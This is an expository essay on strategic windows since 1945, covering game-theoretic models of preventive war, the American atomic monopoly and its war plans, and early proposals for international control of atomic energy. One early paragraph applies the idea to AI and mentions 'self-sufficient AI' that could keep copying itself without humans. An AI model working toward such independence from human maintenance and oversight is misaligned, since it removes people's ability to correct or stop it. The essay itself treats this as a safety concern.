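# Temporary strategic advantages since 1945 and what was done with them

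## What a strategic window is and how a lead can be used

A strategic window is a limited period in which one side can achieve something against another side, or together with it, that it could not achieve later. Most windows rest on a lead, meaning an advantage in weapons, knowledge, wealth or position that rivals will probably reduce in time. Leads shrink mainly through diffusion, the spread of a technology or of knowledge from its first holder to others. Since 1945 governments have several times held a large lead of this kind, or believed that they or a rival did. Their uses of it fall roughly into these kinds:

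- threatening the rival, so that it gives way while it is still weaker
- bargaining, which here means offering to limit or surrender the advantage in return for something the other side controls
- extending the lead by moving to the next weapon or technology before the rival has matched the present one
- setting rules for a new field while few others can operate in it
- hiding the advantage, so that the rival does nothing to remove it
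- building institutions that go on working after their founder has lost its dominance
- paying to reduce a danger, as when a rich state finances the destruction of weapons that a poor one can no longer guard

In every case, a window counts as used if the holder turned its lead into a gain that outlasted the lead. If a rival backs down in a crisis but reopens the dispute once it has caught up, the leader has gained only a few quiet years. A treaty that both sides still keep, or the elimination of a missile, is a more lasting gain. Lock-in means converting a temporary lead into rules or institutions that persist without it. The test is imperfect, since some lasting gains would have come anyway. Letting a window close isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the drawbacks of using it may have outweighed the benefits.

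The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. AI systems still depend on human labour to maintain and reproduce them, and some writers see the time before that dependence ends as a chance to make AI safe. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems and infrastructure that no longer have this dependence and could keep copying themselves if all humans died.

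### Having a lead, knowing it and being able to use it

Being ahead, knowing it and being able to use the lead are separate conditions, though discussions of strategic windows tend to conflate them. Intelligence estimates err in both directions, so a government can be ahead while believing it is behind, or rush to exploit a lead that does not exist. A government that has measured its lead correctly may still lack the aircraft, troops or public support to act on it, a difficulty that historians stress in the case of the American atomic monopoly.

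Some uses of an advantage also require the rival to believe it exists. A rival that doubts the advantage won't yield to a threat based on it or make concessions to have it given up. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example from before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders understood far better than Russia's how good Japan's reformed army had become, and almost all historians who have looked closely think they would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. An advantage that depends on surprise or secrecy loses value when it is revealed, so its holder has to choose between bargaining with it and preserving it.

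### Opportunity and vulnerability

Another political scientist, Van Evera, lists sharp fluctuations in relative power among five causes of war in *Causes of War* and calls them windows of opportunity and vulnerability. A side has a window of opportunity while it can still exploit its own lead, and a window of vulnerability while it is exposed to another side's lead. A single gap in power usually opens both, one for each party. A declining state may also see them in succession, because it can act today but expects to be exposed later.

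That expectation motivates preventive war, which a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state starts a pre-emptive war in response to an attack that seems imminent. In his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera classifies Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as pre-emptive and the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as preventive.

Van Evera describes several ways a window can lead to war. A declining state that expects to fight sooner or later may prefer to fight sooner. It may rush its diplomacy to settle disputes before its power wanes, and make mistakes in its haste. Or it may give up on diplomacy, since the rising side could break any agreement once it is strong. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from windows or from false beliefs in them. He also judges windows to be "common in perception, rare in reality", so his count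 is better evidence of what leaders believe than of real shifts in power. Richard Ned Lebow used historical cases to test how often governments act on the windows they see.

### The commitment problem

It is not obvious why a fading lead should cause a war. War is costly, so two sides that agree about who would win should prefer to divide the stakes in line with the likely result. Fearon's article describes two obstacles to such a deal. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its power has changed. A weak but rising rival can promise to keep its demands modest, but both sides know in advance that no court will hold it to that promise when it is strong.

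In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in each of an endless series of periods, and a declining state either accepts or fights. Let p₁ be the riser's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period on, c the decliner's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. The decliner attacks at once when

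δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, the declining state attacks when its coming loss of strength is too large relative to the harm a war would do to it. It may still attack even if the rising state concedes everything in the first period, because the rising state cannot bind itself to concessions in later periods.

The declining state in this model fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept". It does not expect anyone to attack it later, and neither state misreads the other's motives. Fearon's example is 1914, when Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. He claims only that this logic made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it produced the war by itself.

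In the model, the rising state's only way out is to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength before it has them. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their neighbours compensating gains for this reason. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, doubt that this works for the most consequential weapons. They argue that the necessary transfers would be so large that they would soon threaten the existence of the state making them.

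### A worked example

A two-period case shows the arithmetic. It is a simplification for illustration, and much cruder than the published models.

A leader and a rival divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in period 1, the winner takes both prizes. War costs each side 0.1. The leader would win with probability 0.9 now, and with probability 0.5 if the rival catches up. War now is therefore worth

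0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7

to the leader. Under peace, the most it can get in period 1 is the whole prize, worth 1. In period 2 the rival makes the final offer, and it offers no more than the leader could get by fighting: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the rival is still behind, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it has caught up. If q is the chance that the rival catches up by period 2, peace is worth at most

1 + 0.8 − 0.4q

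Attacking is better only if 1.7 exceeds this sum, which happens when q is above 0.25. A leader who puts the chance of losing its lead at one in ten can get up to 1.76 from peace, so it would wait even if it had no scruples about war.

Now suppose the rival is certain to catch up. Peace is then worth at most 1.4 to the leader and war is worth 1.7, so the leader attacks. Both sides would do better if the rival handed over 0.9 in each period. The leader would get 1.8, and the rival would keep 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it can expect from war. But the leader can't rely on the rival to hand over 0.9 in period 2, because by then 0.4 will be enough to keep the leader from fighting.

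The threshold of 0.25 depends on the chosen numbers. If catching up lowers the leader's odds only to 0.7, q has to exceed 0.5 for the leader to gain from attacking. If the leader makes the final offer, it keeps the gains from avoiding war in period 2, and q has to exceed 0.75. If the leader makes the final offer and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15 or more, the leader does not gain from attacking at any value of q. Under all these changes, a leader still has more reason to attack when its loss is more likely and larger.

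The example also takes from the formal models the assumption that only war settles anything for good. The rival can reopen any agreement after catching up. Agreements last slightly better in Bas and Coe's model, where the existing division stands once both sides have the new weapon, unless one of them would rather fight than live with it. With the example's odds and costs, a leader who enters parity holding everything falls back to 0.6, while one who enters it holding very little rises to 0.4. Past bargaining can therefore add at most 0.2, the combined cost of war, to the leader's share after the lead has gone. On this logic, threats and ordinary bargains should have little lasting effect. The models don't include rules and institutions, and whether these can constrain a rival that has caught up is a historical question.

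### How soon the rival will catch up

In the models before theirs, Bas and Coe point out, the shift in power was certain and everyone foresaw it. They make it a matter of chance. One side has a new weapon, and in each period the other acquires it with probability λ. Let p₁₀ be the holder's chance of victory while it alone has the weapon, p₁₁ its chance when both do, and c₁ and c₂ the two sides' costs of war, which continue in every later period. The holder attacks when

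p₁₀ − c₁ + [δ/(1 − δ)] λ(p₁₀ − p₁₁) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] λ(c₁ + c₂)

The leader therefore never attacks if the shift, p₁₀ − p₁₁, is smaller than the combined costs of war, however certain the rival is to succeed. With the odds and costs of the worked example and δ at 0.9, attacking is worthwhile once the rival's chance of success exceeds one in nine per period. More generally, preventive war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and durable. The two-period example can't show the effect of durability, but over a longer run, a shift that the next invention will soon reverse does less harm to the leader.

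*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) finds, in a model that includes government borrowing, that the most dangerous shifts in power are less probable but more extreme. Bas and Coe's condition suggests the same. A one-in-two chance of a shift of 0.3 and a one-in-four chance of a shift of 0.6 have the same expected size, but the condition subtracts the combined costs of war, 0.2 here, from the shift before multiplying by its probability. The result is 0.05 for the smaller shift and 0.10 for the larger one.

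Bas and Coe's clearest case of a war that did happen is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Northern Maori tribes that had bought firearms from European ships attacked southern tribes that had none, and the northern tribes had reason to think that traders would soon reach the south. Bas and Coe read these raids as preventive. But muskets also made raiding easier, so opportunism would explain much of the pattern too.

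Bas and Coe then let the rival's chance of success rise over time, which is closer to how weapons programmes go. Early on, the leader puts off war because the danger is remote. Its reasons to attack grow as the rival nears success, but the rival may succeed by luck before the leader attacks. They offer this as a partial explanation of American restraint during the atomic monopoly, and grant that the evidence would also fit a judgement that the losses from war would be too great.

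If the leader waits, the rival has a reason to hide its progress. A leader with perfect surveillance could wait until the rival was about to succeed and attack then, when the case for attack is strongest. If the leader sees nothing, it knows only that the rival might succeed in any of many years, and attack may never look urgent. In this model, good intelligence about a programme already under way makes war more likely.

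### Visible and hidden arms programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility because they let the rival choose whether to arm, whereas Bas and Coe take the rival's programme as given. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investments that a government chooses to make. In their model, the new capability arrives after a delay, during which the leader can strike.

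If the leader can see perfectly whether its rival is arming, and would rather fight than accept the resulting shift in power, the rival knows that arming would bring war before it brought any benefit. The rival therefore does not arm, and there is no war. If war would be worse for the leader than the shift, its threat to attack is not credible, and the rival arms without provoking a war.

Deterrence can fail when the leader is unlikely to detect a rival's arms programme. In the proofs that Debs and Monteiro published online, the leader receives a signal that reveals a programme with some probability and never gives a false alarm. The rival is deterred if its gain from arming, multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, is no greater than the cost of the programme. Suppose arming would gain the rival 0.4 and cost it 0.1, and a preventive war would destroy 0.2. Deterrence then requires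 the leader to detect a programme at least 75% of the time. If the detection rate is only 50%, the rival arms two-thirds of the time, and the leader attacks half the time even when it detects nothing. War breaks out two-thirds of the time, and a quarter of those wars are against a rival that was not arming. With no detection at all, the chance of war is 75%, and half the wars are mistaken.

These mistaken wars happen because the leader has seen no sign that the other state is arming but cannot rule it out. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a leader is to launch it against a state that is not arming. They illustrate the argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. That case fits the model only loosely, because the model's signal leaves out the false alarms that real intelligence agencies raise.

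Visibility helps keep the peace when it can still influence a rival's decision to start a programme, but may endanger it once the rival is committed to finishing. A leading state that wants to use its window to reach an arms agreement therefore has reason to offer one early and ask for inspection. It also has options between attacking and doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own and responds with limited containment short of war. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to feign cooperation, so the declining state can learn more about the other's aims from whether it cooperates. In the model, these signals are informative enough to make preventive war unnecessary even under large shifts in power, unless the declining state already knows that their goals are incompatible.

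## The American atomic monopoly as a threat, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most informed Americans expected the monopoly to end, though their guesses about when differed by decades. Its most direct use was as a threat. Washington could demand that the Soviet Union give way in disputes over Europe or abandon its own bomb project, and could go to war if Moscow refused. The strength of the threat depended on how many bombs the United States had and whether it could deliver them.

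### Bombs and bombers

For most of the period there were very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official totals:

| Year | Weapons in stock | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
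| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

The thirteen bombs of 1947 each had an explosive force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, close to that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

These totals probably overstate what the Air Force could have used at short notice. In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took the weapons over from the Army. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the Commission's official history, describes what it inherited as little more than the remnants of the wartime project. That April it probably had parts for about seven bombs but no complete weapon. The Commission guarded its secrets so closely that few officers knew what the bombs could do until the end of 1947.

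The Army Air Forces had set up the Strategic Air Command in March 1946 to fly long-range bombing missions, but the command had neither the bombs nor control over their assembly. Each bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only large bombers could lift one. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), 22 B-29s could carry atomic weapons in 1947, and the command had half the manpower it was meant to have. In 1949 only 44% of its aircraft were ready for combat.

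Crews would also have struggled to find their targets. By 1947 Air Force planners had a list of more than 5,000, about 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union. Many were no longer worth attacking, and nobody could locate some of the others. The United States had no spies inside the country before 1949. Much of the planners' information came from Project Wringer, which questioned former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet army. A good deal of this information was out of date.

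Some of this weakness was a choice. In *Building a Strategic Air Force*, Moody (1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947. He attributes the delay to the difficult postwar reorganisation of the armed services and a lack of resources and technical knowledge. Tight budgets then slowed the work further. In May 1948 President Harry Truman announced a ceiling of $15 billion for the 1950 military budget. The services asked for $29 billion, and later calculated that maintaining their existing capabilities would cost $23.6 billion. Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion.

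### What the war plans assumed

Within two weeks of Japan's formal surrender, officers began to calculate how many bombs they would need for an atomic war against the Soviet Union, and they wanted far more than existed. In September 1945 Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent an estimate to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Norstad allowed roughly three bombs per city, or 39 for 15 priority cities, and added 20 for enemy bases and for blocking straits and canals, for a total of 59. He expected only 48% of the bombs to be effective, so he raised the minimum to 123. The same calculation for 66 cities gave 466. Groves replied that these numbers were excessive, because one bomb had destroyed Hiroshima as a city without levelling all of it.

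The next planners had no reliable information about the stockpile. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the armed services' first joint plan that year involved dropping 196 on twenty Soviet urban centres.

Pincher, a series of drafts from the same year, dealt with a Soviet invasion of the Middle East and Western Europe. Planners estimated that the Soviet Union and its satellites had 197 divisions and the Western allies 17, and they expected to lose most of the continent. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India were to attack Soviet industry with atomic bombs immediately, while the United States mobilised for an invasion that the bombing might make unnecessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, never formally approved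 Pincher, and one Air Force general admitted that there would not be enough aircraft for all the bases on its charts.

Broiler, a 1947 plan, was more specific. It assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven for Moscow, and assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, enough to repeat the attack if necessary. The United States had about 50 by June 1948. The B-29 could not reach some of the targets and return, so Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions.

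The war plan Halfmoon followed in 1948. Under it, Allied troops would retreat to the Rhine and probably leave the continent by sea. About 15 days after the Soviet attack, bombers would begin the atomic offensive from Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. Transport aircraft first had to carry dismantled bombs to those bases from the United States, and the Berlin airlift was already using a large part of the cargo fleet. The Cairo–Suez area had only one runway long enough for the B-29, and the planners were unsure whether a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb could use it. In early 1949 they enlarged Halfmoon into Trojan, which assigned 133 bombs to seventy cities, or 147 bombs by Battle's count. The stock of 170 bombs was now large enough to supply the plan.

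As the shortage of bombs eased, the Joint Chiefs needed to know what an atomic offensive would achieve if it went as planned. In 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack on seventy cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but have no appreciable effect on the population's will to resist. The attack might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight" by seeming to confirm Soviet propaganda about the United States. The committee saw speed as the clearest benefit, since nothing else could do serious damage to the Soviet war economy so quickly. A separate committee that advised the Joint Chiefs thought the damage estimate was too low.

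American bombers would also have had trouble reaching their targets. Early in 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group examined Offtackle, the plan that replaced Trojan, and found that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the sorties the plan required. The group expected the command to lose half its bombers in daylight raids and a third in night raids. Even in the last year of the monopoly, then, an American attack would probably have started a long war, with the Soviet army in Western Europe and most Soviet industry intact.

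### Pressure in London and Berlin

Secretary of State James Byrnes brought up the bomb at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945. He reportedly told Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket and let him have it. Battle takes the remark as typical of a "wild west" mentality in the administration. It was more a heavy-handed joke than an ultimatum, since Byrnes set no deadline and didn't tie the bomb to any particular demand. The conference broke up without agreement.

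The Berlin crisis was a more serious test. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the land routes into the western sectors of the city, although only the United States had the bomb. In July Truman sent B-29s to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but these lacked the modifications for carrying atomic weapons, and the bombs stayed in the United States. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months, and lifted it only after the airlift had supplied the city through a winter. The bombers did not get the land routes reopened. They may have helped to discourage Soviet attacks on the transport planes, but this is hard to establish because Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

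A threat also depends on what the other side believes about it. Trojan said that Soviet leaders must not have "the slightest doubt" about American willingness to use the bomb. Yet until September 1948 American planners had no presidential ruling on whether they could count on using it. The government kept the size of the stockpile secret from most of its own officers, and publishing it before 1948 would have weakened the threat. Several Soviet agents had worked inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, so this secrecy may have misled American planners more than it misled Soviet leaders.

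### Stalin's response

Stalin knew about the American programme before Truman hinted at it in July 1945. After Hiroshima he reportedly told the leaders of his own programme that "the balance has been destroyed", and he made the bomb the country's highest priority. The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts this in a book review in American Scientist (2010). He adds that a month after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman that keeping the bomb as an Anglo-American possession would almost certainly provoke "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character".

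Soviet scientists had begun to work out the physics during the war, before the American monopoly, but Hiroshima made Stalin willing to spend more of the economy on the programme. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon* that this involved taking heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe, searching Central Asia for uranium, running an international spy network and sacrificing the needs of an impoverished population, all with the army still mobilised.

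Soviet leaders played down the bomb in public. Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In October 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, a senior colleague of Stalin's, called the American monopoly "temporary". Two weeks later Molotov said that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, and in 1948 the diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky called the monopoly an "illusion". In Gordin's view, it suited Moscow to suggest before 1949 that it already had the bomb, because this might deter an American strike. After the August 1949 test, Moscow had reason to stay silent, because an announcement might provoke a strike before the Soviet Union had built up a stockpile. Truman announced the test instead, on 23 September.

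Soviet diplomacy did not soften either. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. An adversary that feared the bomb might well have behaved this way, because concessions would have shown Washington that the threat worked. The Soviet Union could therefore appear indifferent in public while rushing to build its own bomb in secret, and together these left the United States less and less time to use its lead.

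### The case for attacking first

A number of American officers wanted to use that time for a preventive war. They believed that most attacking bombers would get through any defence, that an atomic attack could come without warning, and that one such attack might cripple the country before it could mobilise. They concluded that the only effective defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. General Orvil Anderson, who taught this doctrine as commandant of the Air War College from 1947, had already argued in a report on the bombing of Japan that such a strike was legally self-defence. He reasoned that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction.

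Similar arguments reached the White House. A board that included the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several senior officers evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In its final report, in December 1947, the board recommended revising "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that American forces could attack before an enemy inflicted significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that these paragraphs concerned legislation that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack.

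Much of this advice blurred the difference between preventive war and pre-emption, and the Bikini board's wording could be read as referring only to pre-emption. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in 1948, said he wanted to be able to strike first once he could see an attack coming, but did not want to attack Russia the next day. His predecessor, General George Kenney, went further and denied that an American attack would be a preventive war, "because we are already at war". Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the board, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons, but he did so in a classified memo.

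The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known civilian case for using the monopoly as a threat. Between 1945 and 1948 he wanted the Western powers to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He hoped that Moscow would give way. If it did not, he thought a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but less so than the war he expected later between two atomic powers. His proposal needed a threat that Moscow would believe and that the West could carry out. It also rested on his forecast of an atomic war between the two sides, which had not happened by the end of the century.

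Truman rejected preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile warns that Truman was reading the later idea of deterrence back into these years, when his military planners were thinking mainly about how to win a war. His writing at the time was less consistent. In June 1946 he wrote a note to himself, quoted by Bas and Coe, about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The note is poor evidence of policy, though, because his government built only four bombs in the following year.

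The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

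How urgent any of this seemed depended on when people expected the Soviet Union to succeed. Gordin has collected forecasts from the time, including these:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret | 1960–65 |
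| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years, possibly after 1970 | 1952 or later |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

All of these estimates put the first Soviet test too late. Less than a year before the test, the CIA's most probable date for it was still almost four years too late. Senator Arthur Vandenberg erred in the other direction in December 1945, when he thought the Soviets might need only two years to build a bomb, but he soon changed this to no more than five.

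People with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that his organisation had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he did not allow for what Stalin could force the country to do about them. He also seems to have left espionage out of his forecast, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did. The physicists thought mainly about the physics, which they knew Soviet scientists could manage. Their forecasts were more accurate because physics was the only part of the work that terror could not speed up, and they paid little attention to the rest.

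The forecasters who said five years also agreed less than they seemed to. Some meant five years to a first test, while others may have meant a working reactor, a stockpile or bombers able to reach America. People who said "five years" in 1945 said the same in 1947 and again in 1949, so the expected date kept moving later. The Air Force, which would deliver the bomb, favoured early dates, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured late ones.

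### Why Truman's government held back

Bas and Coe use these forecasts to argue that American restraint was a decision to put off war while the danger still looked remote. American officials agreed that a Soviet bomb would be a serious setback, since it would remove their main military advantage and expose American cities to surprise attack. But they thought it unlikely before 1951 and most likely by 1953, so they had no reason to start a war in 1947, or even to prepare for one. On this account, the Soviet Union got through the dangerous period partly by luck, because its scientists and spies succeeded before Washington thought the matter urgent.

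The usual explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is that it was too weak. Marc Trachtenberg, and Debs and Monteiro in an early version of their work, have argued that the losses in a war would have been too great. The United States had demobilised, Soviet troops could retaliate against Western Europe, and the bombs and target information were inadequate. Bas and Coe reply that this weakness itself needs explaining, because the United States could have strengthened its forces between 1946 and 1948 if it had wanted to. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea, it greatly strengthened them within two years. George Quester and Scott Silverstone make the same objection but prefer a moral explanation. They argue that American ideals ruled out an unprovoked attack that would kill millions of civilians, and that officials believed the public would never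 support one.

A lack of preparation fits all of these accounts, as Bas and Coe admit, but the timing of the rearmament helps somewhat in choosing between them. If Washington was only postponing its preparations, it should have begun them about two years before a Soviet bomb became a serious possibility. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest date for a bomb at mid-1950 and the probable date at mid-1953. A government planning for the earliest date would already have been rearming, while one planning for the probable date could have waited until 1951. Truman held the budget down through 1948 and 1949, which fits planning for the probable date. But according to Battle, he did so because he feared that rearmament would look like preparation for war and provoke one. A president keeping a preventive war in reserve is unlikely to have reasoned that way.

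Their explanation also does not easily account for what happened after August 1949. The forecasts were now worthless, and the Soviet stock of bombs would only grow. The United States had 170 bombs and built 264 more in the following year, while the Soviet Union had very few. If the United States had held back mainly because it expected a long monopoly, support for an attack should have grown within the government at this point. Truman approved the development of the hydrogen bomb and began to rearm, but the official policy was still to contain the Soviet Union. Bas and Coe end their analysis at the Soviet test because in their model power shifts as soon as the rival has the weapon. In practice, the Soviet Union needed years to build an arsenal that could do comparable damage to the United States.

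Waiting was also attractive because the American stockpile was growing, from nine bombs to 170 in three years, whereas the model keeps the leader's chance of victory fixed until the rival catches up. An official who expected the Soviet bomb in 1953 therefore had military reasons to prefer a war in 1951 to one in 1947, apart from any wish to put off the burdens of war. Because forecasts put the Soviet bomb years away, the weakness of the early arsenal was a reason to wait.

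Weakness seems the best explanation for American restraint in the first two or three years, when hardly any bombs existed and the planners did not know where to drop them. The forecasts help to explain why Truman tolerated this weakness for so long. Neither explains 1949 and 1950 well, when the objection to starting a war probably mattered more, though Soviet divisions could still have overrun Western Europe. That objection applied only to starting a war, since the same government approved plans to drop atomic bombs on dozens of cities if the Soviet Union began one.

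### Wasted, never usable or quietly useful

The United States did not seriously try to obtain a usable atomic threat. It built just eleven bombs in 1946 and 1947 together, so it never learned what such a threat might have won in negotiations. This criticism is easier to defend than the harsher one, that the United States wasted its monopoly by not starting a preventive war. Bas and Coe, citing Quester, say the case for such a war looks substantial in hindsight. That case assumes the war would have been short and successful, which the Harmon committee gave little reason to believe, and it overlooks that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to open war with each other.

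Others think the monopoly was never usable. Battle calls American atomic power before 1950 a paper tiger. Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that in the later arms race the Soviet Union matched each American advance and the United States could never take advantage of its superiority. The stockpile and war plans up to 1948 strongly support the view that the monopoly was unusable. The case is weaker for 1949, when the United States had enough bombs to do enormous damage, even if it could not have won quickly.

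The third view is that the monopoly restrained the Soviet Union without the United States having to exploit it. Bas and Coe point out that before 1949 the Soviet Union took care not to provoke the United States into war, even though American troops had largely left Western Europe. Once it had the bomb it became bolder, and in 1950 it approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South. The Berlin blockade does not fit this pattern, since Stalin risked it while the monopoly was intact. The war in Korea also had other causes, and it began when the American stockpile was far larger than it had been during the blockade. American studies at the time concluded that the Soviet Union did not want a major war for several years, and if so, there was little for the bomb to deter.

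No Soviet concession from these years can be traced to the bomb with any confidence. But the bomb may have made Western governments less afraid of the Soviet army while they started the Marshall Plan and NATO, both of which had effects that lasted well beyond 1949.

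## The Baruch Plan and the offer to give up the monopoly

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. It proposed that an international authority take charge of the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country, and said it would surrender its bombs once the authority was working. A deal would have replaced a temporary lead with a lasting ban on any country having the bomb. By the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed, though they had not formally ended.

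### First approaches, 1944 and 1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr put the idea of international control to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before there was a bomb. His memorandum for Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but he did not work out how anyone would check compliance or in what order countries would act. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

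If Debs and Monteiro are right that visibility helps most before a rival commits to arming, 1944 was a better time to talk to the Soviets than 1946. But Soviet agents were already reporting on the atomic bomb project, so telling Stalin about it would have shown trust more than it would have given him new information.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, also favoured an agreement. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, they advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They recommended sharing scientific information and letting an international body inspect laboratories and plants.

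Secretary of War Henry Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask for in return. In December 1944 he told Roosevelt to give Moscow nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as freer government inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had decided that Moscow would never agree to this, and he was more worried about an arms race. His memorandum that month proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in which the Soviets would agree not to develop a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bombs it had. He included no inspections or penalties. When the Cabinet discussed the memorandum, some of those present thought he wanted to hand Stalin the bomb.

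In November, Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then gradually open their raw materials and plants to United Nations inspectors. Only at the end would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had found that the bomb did not make Soviet diplomats more willing to compromise, took a version of this plan to Moscow in December. His omission of key passages about the stages upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

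### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, which included Bush, Conant and General Groves, asked five consultants to prepare a U.S. proposal for the commission. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others the physics and did much of the drafting. The other three were company executives. The consultants' proposal, published in March 1946, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

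In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the usual starting point, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would not work. Producing atomic energy for power involves many of the same steps as producing it for bombs. Under such a ban, a country could lawfully own almost everything it needed for a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

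The consultants thought the inspectors' job nearly impossible. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank, check accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able scientists would want to do this. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Constant challenges to a country's good faith would also create suspicion, and a government that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme.

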